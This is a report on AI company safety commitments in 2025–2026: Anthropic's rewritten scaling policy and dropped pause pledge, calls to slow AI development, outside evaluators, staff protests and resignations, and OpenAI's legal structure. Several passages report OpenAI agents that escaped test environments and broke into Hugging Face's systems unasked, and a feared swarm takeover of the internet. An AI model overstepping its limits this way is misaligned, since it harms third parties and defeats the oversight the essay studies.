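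Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards without lowering any it already had. It used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it only if rivals are careful too or Anthropic has a clear lead.

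One requirement that Anthropic deleted was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but wrote that it was getting harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Anthropic had just published a report on Opus 4.6 similar to the written case, so the requirement would not have been a heavy burden.

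Anthropic offered two new kinds of document in return. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that it considers ambitious but achievable, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't meet it. By April it had met two of them, by launching research projects on security and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than achieving the "unprecedented" level of security that Anthropic hopes for.

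The Risk Reports go further than the documents that usually accompany a new model. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Anthropic must explain in them whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain that reasoning and describe what it has done to get governments to act. The old escape clause called for a similar admission, so part of that clause remains.

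Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it remained free to pause in cases the policy doesn't cover, which was already true. It later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, the power to request external reviews. In the July version, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

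Anthropic also clarified that AI would count as dramatically speeding up AI research only if the overall pace of progress doubled. If the pace would have halved without AI tools but holds steady because of them, Anthropic doesn't consider the threshold crossed.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had planned to add safeguards when a model reached one of its thresholds, and had hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. But Anthropic found that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its tests for biological risk, for example, were inconclusive, so they gave it little evidence to persuade anyone else. Meanwhile, politicians in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

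Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

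Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on bad incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the expected security in place by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something almost as drastic. Judging a model dangerous could therefore have stopped the company's main work, which gave staff a strong reason to judge it safe. He thinks public targets work best when they are difficult but achievable, as the ASL-3 classifiers turned out to be.

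His point about incentives is good, but it applies to any rule with serious consequences. A factory manager also has a reason to ignore a fire alarm if every alarm stops production. The usual remedy is to have someone else check the alarm, and Anthropic could have done the same while keeping its rule.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would alert the world. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected that it would make Anthropic look deluded and that some rivals would treat it as a chance to get ahead. He could imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but he didn't trust anyone to describe them properly in advance.

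### Whether it was a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports work on AI safety, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he accused Anthropic of breaking a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they answered that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to it. He wrote that the most they told him was that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, and that none of them said it depended on what other companies did. He added that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the rule at any time.

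These are a critic's recollections of private conversations, but they fit what Anthropic wrote publicly in 2023. Other critics said people had made career decisions based on the pledge. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards over time, but not to remove the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause. The first version of the policy supports them, since Anthropic wrote in it that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level.

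Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals, and that his earlier writing on such policies had discussed escape clauses. He wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. He said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He also disputed that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, since he had started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky's own statements had been reasonable, and said his complaint was about what other employees had told him. One critic pointed out that Karnofsky has a financial interest in the company.

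Williams and Freund started out rather negative about the change and became more positive as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they think was best. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

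Williams and Freund still have concerns. Releasing an unsafe model would have broken the pledge, and they don't expect a Risk Report admitting unacceptable danger to cause as much outcry as that would have. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for models above a certain capability, without giving up much. And if the real problem is that companies can't slow down alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

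They also feared that rivals would weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports. xAI removed its honesty threshold four months later, and OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its framework. There is no clear evidence that either was following Anthropic.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

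Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was consistent with this view, since it applied to later and more dangerous models. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

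His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The plan is similar to version 3.0 in that Anthropic will be more open whatever its rivals do, but wants others to join in before it accepts a limit on its speed.

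In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Kaplan, who had defended ending the pause pledge on similar grounds, was one of the signatories.

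Rivals welcomed Amodei's essay within hours. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, which noted that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back capabilities is a much weaker measure than Amodei's proposal, because some of the dangers Amodei described arise before a model is released.

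### What Anthropic had done by December

By mid-October, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the evaluators seem to have won some concessions in the negotiations.

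Other evaluators have a more limited role. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needed the company's permission to publish its review. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which limits their independence.

Still, METR's access is much closer to what Amodei promised than OpenAI's agreements were to what Altman promised. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

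There is less evidence of the wider slowdown. On 5 November METR published an analysis of 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from a separate project that had begun before the evaluator scheme. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the increase (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The data ended in October, so they can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards.

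Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised an analysis of where the company stood against its own policy.

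That analysis matters because METR's estimate is close to one of Anthropic's definitions of a "highly capable" model, which is that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's definition, however, covers AI capabilities as a whole and uses a stricter baseline. If Anthropic has crossed that threshold, the rewrite changed its obligations. Under version 2.2, such a dramatic acceleration required security against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic would have had to either pause until it had that security or use its escape clause. Since version 3.0, whether it has to delay depends on its rivals.

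In his second essay, in November, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. He also proposed a legal speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The July policy didn't clearly require the training delay or the pause in releases that Anthropic announced that month.

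### Surrender, new meaning or correction

The policy's revisions support the view that Anthropic gave in to competition. In 2023 it refused to use rivals' models as an excuse. In 2024 it allowed itself that excuse in a footnote, and in 2026 it made rivals' behaviour central to the policy. It also acted before it had to, since it wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which careful companies pause while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen. The incentive view predicts this sort of early rewrite as thresholds come closer.

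But a company that only wanted freedom to compete could more easily have kept the pledge, enjoyed the good publicity and used the escape clause when necessary. Anthropic instead announced the change and accepted the criticism. The November delay also fits this reading poorly, although the delay is short.

Another possibility is that Anthropic kept its label as the careful company but changed what the label meant, as Gioia and colleagues would expect. In 2023, it meant not building what the company couldn't make safe. By 2026, it meant staying near the front of AI development, being candid about the dangers and urging everyone to slow down together. The policy kept its name, and Kaplan denied that there had been a U-turn. Habryka's conversations support this reading, because they suggest that many employees once took the pledge literally. Karnofsky's account complicates it, because if he and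 others never expected Anthropic to pause alone, the label had two meanings from the start and the company's leaders chose between them in 2026.

Anthropic says it corrected a promise it could not keep. RAND's finding partly supports this, and so do Williams and Freund's doubts that Anthropic would ever have paused. But RAND's finding is about safeguards, and a company that can't build them can still pause. Anthropic made the pledge for exactly that case and promised to plan its finances around it. It could have kept the pledge, but it could not then have been sure of staying at the frontier.

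Dropping the pause pledge was justified only if staying at the frontier mattered more than keeping the promise, and Anthropic's leaders think it did. Their argument for staying near the frontier comes from the company's founding story. They may well believe it, but they would also need it if they only wanted to stay ahead.

A change of meaning therefore fits the record best, and competition is the most likely reason for it. Identity did not bind Anthropic to its pledge, because the same founding story could justify keeping it or dropping it. Identity may still help explain why the company let METR in and delayed its next model. Drafts and messages from the year of rewriting would be the best evidence against this conclusion. If they show that staff worried mainly about distorted risk assessments and rarely discussed rivals' progress, Anthropic's own explanation would deserve more credit.

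## Do employees hold companies to their pledges?

An organisation's identity exists only in its members' minds, so the identity view depends on what employees do when managers weaken a pledge. If employees see the pledge as part of who they are, many are likely to object and some to leave.

The economist Albert Hirschman described these two responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. Managers also take complaints more seriously when they think the complainers might leave. But people who have left can no longer object from inside, and those who care most are often the first to leave. Hirschman saw this with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained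 the most had switched to lorries.

### Google and Project Maven

In early 2018, Google employees learned that their company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. They wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to withdraw Google from the project and announce that the company would never build "warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it, and eventually nearly 4,000.

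The protesting Google employees' main argument was about identity. In passages that Common Dreams (2018) quoted, they wrote that Google's "unique history", its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart, so it made no difference to them that Microsoft and Amazon were also working for the military. Some employees also left in protest. Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* cites a count of about a dozen, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of dozens.

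In June, Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and within days Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the employees had asked for. The weapons ban covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, so a tool that sorted video for military analysts might have been allowed. Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as search and rescue. The employees gained no say in whether Google kept its promises. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

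### The end of the weapons pledge

Google deleted the promise on 4 February 2025. The blog post it published that day didn't mention the deletion, according to a letter from three US senators (Senator Markey's office, 2025). When reporters asked about the change, Google referred them to the post, which argued that democracies should lead in AI development (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Several employees posted their dismay on the company's internal message board, one of them with a meme about Pichai (Langley, *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons*, 2025), but Google did not restore the promise.

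A larger protest came in April 2026, when Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse. They argued that Google couldn't see or stop what the military did on those networks. They also asked him to act on "the values on which this company was built", according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. Google signed the deal hours later.

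IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google's contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose". The contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the deal through private conversations. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, that nobody evaluated a framework he had proposed, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said afterwards that the company's AI principles hadn't changed. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in Britain, complained in April that managers were asking staff to trust them while leaving everything "very broad". She resigned in October over the military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon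 Contract*, 2026). A Google director had resigned for similar reasons in June (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026).

### Why the later protests failed

Google had more to gain from military work in 2026 than in 2018. The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, while the classified deals with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. Google was also competing with Amazon and Microsoft for government business. Refusal looked far riskier too, because the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the same terms.

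Employees were also in a weaker position than in 2018. Google's parent company had grown from about 85,000 employees that year to more than 180,000 by 2025, and the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.3%. Objecting had become riskier, since Google had dismissed dozens of people in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Many experienced organisers had also left, including most of the known leaders of a separate 2018 walkout over sexual harassment.

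Timing also mattered. In 2018, employees had several months to organise before Google had to decide whether to renew the contract. In 2025, employees found out that Google had changed its principles only after the fact. The 2026 letter reached Pichai on the day Google signed.

The incentive view explains most of this. Some employees still believed that Google was different, and said so in much the same words, but the company now had stronger reasons to ignore them. The identity view can explain the smaller number of signatures if fewer employees thought of Google as the company that doesn't work on weapons. But people who agreed with the letter may also have kept quiet because they expected to lose.

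### The revolt at OpenAI

Employees were far more powerful at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025).

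The signatories may have been defending the mission. They accused the board of undermining it, and the company could hardly make AI safe if it lost nearly all its researchers. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and cared a great deal about safety, also signed.

The employees may also have been defending their equity. Investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned. Microsoft was an ordinary profit-seeking company with no charter to benefit humanity, so moving there made more sense for people who were loyal to their colleagues and wanted to keep working with them than for people whose first loyalty was to OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

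The number of signatures doesn't separate these motives, because almost everyone signed. Recent recruits had few shares they could sell, but they could lose the shares they expected to receive later. Refusing was also awkward when nearly all their colleagues had signed.

The board had concerns about safety that it didn't explain to staff. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in The Atlantic based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to that article, directors had found that Altman hadn't been open with them about several matters, including a breach of the rules for reviewing the safety of new releases. Some employees might not have signed if they had known this.

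The revolt is therefore weak evidence about how much OpenAI's staff valued its safety commitments, but it shows that they could force the company to reverse a major decision within days. Their threat worked because they acted together, had other jobs to go to, and had investors who also wanted the decision reversed. Employees at AI companies have never made a threat on that scale to save a safety pledge.

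### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

People who quit over safety in 2024 gave clearer evidence of their motives, because some stood to lose money. When Leike resigned in May, he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He thought it should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He soon joined Anthropic.

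Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left by August, and that they had mostly given up one by one. But John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic that month, said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment research, not because OpenAI had failed to support it.

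Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company or mention the agreements. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he thought he would lose most of his family's wealth. After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and let them keep their equity.

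Such terms weaken both of Hirschman's remedies. An employee who leaves silently gives outsiders no reason to pressure the company, and colleagues who stay may never learn the reason. We therefore can't treat the small number of public protests before 2024 as a sign that employees were satisfied.

### Letters and resignations in 2026

By 2026 employees were speaking much more openly. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned. He didn't say exactly why, but wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). Later that month Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and its staff don't seem to have organised any public protest. This counts somewhat against the identity view, because many staff had reportedly told outsiders that the pledge was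 binding.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July had 1,224 signatures within about a day. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it did not yet call for a slowdown, which made it easier to sign. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request.

| Staff letter | Signatures | Approximate share of staff | Did managers agree? | What happened |
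|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Nearly 4,000 | 5% | No | Google let the contract end and published its weapons pledge |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 700 | Over 90% | The board didn't, but most executives did | Altman returned |
| Google, April 2026 | More than 600 | 0.3% | No | Google signed the deal |
| Several companies, July 2026 | 1,224 | 4% at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies endorsed the letter |

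Only the 2018 letter led managers who disagreed with it to change their policy. The July letter described many employees' fears to the government, but it contained no request for any company to keep a particular promise.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on the early stage of training, after doing similar work at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In his view, many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the dangers to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). If he is right, Anthropic stays in the race partly because it sees itself as the careful company.

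Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after only four months, before he had earned any equity. But he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He worried about what it would do as the pressure increased. His resignation was a protest against the AI race as a whole, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic had broken its pledges.

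Several colleagues publicly supported him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best and its current models posed little risk, but that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that some employees at AI companies were urging top executives to pause development. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wanted to help workers together "hold a company to its safety commitments", and encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

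Altman soon told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his call for the industry to do so four days after Coxon resigned. The timing suggests that employees had some influence, but both men had already supported the general idea of slowing down in July, and the attack on Hugging Face gave them another reason to speak.

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October, he criticised its everyday culture. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company was too confident it could fix problems as they arose, and should work more like a nuclear plant or a busy airport, with slower planning and several layers of protection. He had led the writing of safety reports for twelve major releases and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, but he thought stronger incentives would have to come from outside the company (Voice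 of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*).

OpenAI replied that it was improving its monitoring, working more with outside evaluators, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary. It had recently done both. At about the same time, it dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the dismissals were justified, but other employees may have become more cautious about what they shared.

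On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest internal models were too unsafe to release. Some thought the problems were fixable, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profits first (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*).

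OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt its own interests. These replies, and both companies' delays that autumn, suggest that managers accepted at least part of the criticism. But managers saw the same test results as the employees, so it's unclear whether the employees caused the delays.

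### Whether to stay or leave

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies, arguing that safety work inside them isn't slowing the AI race enough (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026). He admits there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has a stake in their decision, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit them.

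If many of them follow his advice, the companies they leave may become less careful. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them care enough about its safety pledges to fight for them. Each year, 25% of this group and 5% of everyone else leave. The company fills the vacancies, and one in five recruits is equally committed. After three years, the committed share has fallen from 20% to about 12%, although nobody has changed their mind. Managers hear fewer objections and may conclude that the staff now agree with them.

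This would be hard to notice from outside, because people usually read falling staff turnover as a sign that employees are more content. In the example, total turnover falls from 9% a year to about 8% because the company has fewer people left who are likely to quit.

Departures can also make another company more careful. Leike took his safety concerns from OpenAI to Anthropic, and if enough people like him do the same, Anthropic becomes more committed to safety and OpenAI less so. Competition for staff would then widen the differences between the companies' identities. But someone who leaves the leading companies altogether, as Bengio recommends, doesn't make any of them more careful.

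Employees who stay rather than resign can sometimes change a decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns. But Turner failed to persuade Google's managers even though he had access to senior people. Employees have more influence over whether a particular model is judged ready than over a contract that top executives have already decided to sign.

Employees who stay can also make a company look safer than it is. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing the company of marketing itself as safe while racing to build AI that improves itself. If the critics are right, every respected safety researcher Anthropic employs makes that marketing more convincing. This objection applies mainly to employees who keep quiet. Hubinger's presence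 may reassure customers, but his public warning that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence should worry them.

Employees have the strongest case for staying if they can influence releases, can speak freely, and would probably be replaced by someone less careful. The case for leaving is stronger for those who have already tried and failed to change a decision. Coxon described a third group who are resigned to the race, keep their heads down and try to make their own work safe. They may do useful research, but they don't hold the company to its pledges.

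### What the figures can't show

In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. This fits the idea that Anthropic attracts committed people and keeps them, but its shares were also rising quickly in value, which gave all employees a reason to stay. The figures don't separate safety researchers from other staff, and they predate the resignations of 2026.

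The July letter is the nearest thing to a survey of employee opinion. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided each company's signatories by its headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may have been more worried, or they may have found it easier to sign a letter that their own chief executive supported. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen it. The headcounts include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

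We can't infer from Axios' two dozen sources what share of employees agreed with them, because alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. An anonymous annual survey by an outside organisation would be much better evidence. The organisation could ask employees which promises they think bind their company and what they would do if managers dropped one, then ask them again if they leave. Comparing the answers of leavers and stayers would show whether a company was losing the people most likely to defend its pledges.

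## Can a company's legal structure protect its founding mission?

Employees can leave, change their minds or lose an argument with managers, so the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote their missions into their organisations' legal structures. They wanted to prevent mission drift, in which an organisation's actions gradually move away from its founding purpose. A legal structure can give control to people whose duty is to the mission rather than to investors, and it can make the mission hard to change.

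### Why well-meaning shareholders sell to a harmful owner

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way companies lose their missions, which they called amoral drift. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains their argument and applies it to AI.

Suppose thousands of people own shares in a clean factory, and a bidder offers them a high price because it plans to save money by polluting the river. One of them would make $1,000 by selling her shares. If the decision were hers alone, she would give up $5,000 to protect the river. But her shares have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, so refusing to sell is worth 50 cents to her, and she sells. The other owners reason in the same way, so the bidder gets the factory even though nearly all of them wanted a clean river.

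A board that wants to keep its job may therefore pollute first, so that no bidder can offer more. Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe, wrongly, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price, so a company can drift from its mission even when nobody is trying to buy it. They suggest that founders protect a mission by writing it into the company's charter, giving some shares extra votes, or setting up a board like that of a charitable foundation.

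*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who said Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have had to sell even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation is meant to avoid this by requiring directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But courts rarely second-guess how directors balance these, and the people affected can't sue over it, so a board may put safety first but doesn't have to.

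### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding certificate said its technology would benefit the public and that it would seek to make the technology open source "when applicable". OpenAI had no shareholders, and usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue it for straying from its purpose.

Donations couldn't pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first, without getting a seat on the board, and agreed to cap its profits at 100 times its investment. This loose cap would have let Microsoft make $100 billion from that first billion.

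In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its main power by dismissing Sam Altman, but a staff revolt forced it to take him back. A year later, investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company. OpenAI then negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May 2025 it announced that it would keep the nonprofit in control but remove the cap on profits, according to The Elysian.

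OpenAI completed the change that October. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the corporation's shares and the right to appoint all of the corporation's directors.

| Structure | Main safeguards | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | No shareholders; an aim of open-source technology | OpenAI took on investors and now keeps most of its leading technology closed |
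| Capped-profit subsidiary, 2019 | A limit on investors' profits; a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI removed the limit; the board dismissed Altman but couldn't make it last |
| Public benefit corporation, 2025 | Directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions; a safety committee can halt releases | The committee has delayed models, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |

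The attorneys general secured 20 concessions from OpenAI in 2025, according to the September update from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. They had this influence because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic did not need their permission to drop its pause pledge.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. In many other cases, he said, the committee's requests for information had caused delays, and nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's legal structure affects what the company does. But Kolter was testifying in a trial about whether OpenAI had stayed true to its mission, and OpenAI hasn't published details of when or why the committee acted.

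Not For Private Gain also found reasons to doubt the committee's independence. Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to name a second such director, but it hadn't done so after ten months. The committee's members work part-time, and the coalition found no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. OpenAI also hadn't disclosed whether the committee knew that models had escaped their test environments before they attacked Hugging Face.

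### The missing word

OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which OpenAI released in November 2025, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, thinks the change shows that profit now comes before safety, and that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards to safety when their mission doesn't mention it (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*).

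Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, disagrees. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says that losing the word matters little because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. He is probably right about the legal effect, since a committee that can halt a release protects safety more than the word did. But the deletion makes it harder for people inside OpenAI to argue that the mission demands caution, because they can no longer quote the word.

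Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray distinguish OpenAI's legal purpose from its public mission statements, and argue that people who confuse the two miss how far the company has drifted. The purpose clause in the 2015 certificate didn't mention safety, but it did say OpenAI would seek to open-source technology "when applicable". By that standard, keeping its best models closed is a bigger departure than dropping "safely" from its mission statement, although "when applicable" left the company wide discretion.

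The University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit* (2026) summarises findings that OpenAI added safeguards at each stage, but that its need for capital and its dependence on a few big funders weakened them. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and its committee can stop a release, so Andhov goes too far in saying that the mission has been "hollowed out" and moved to a Foundation with no direct control over the business. Her point that formal powers are only as good as the board using them is stronger, because directors are mostly overseeing themselves when nearly the same people sit on both boards.

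### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, then sued it in 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, "stole a charity". He wanted OpenAI to pay more than $130 billion to its own nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo its restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

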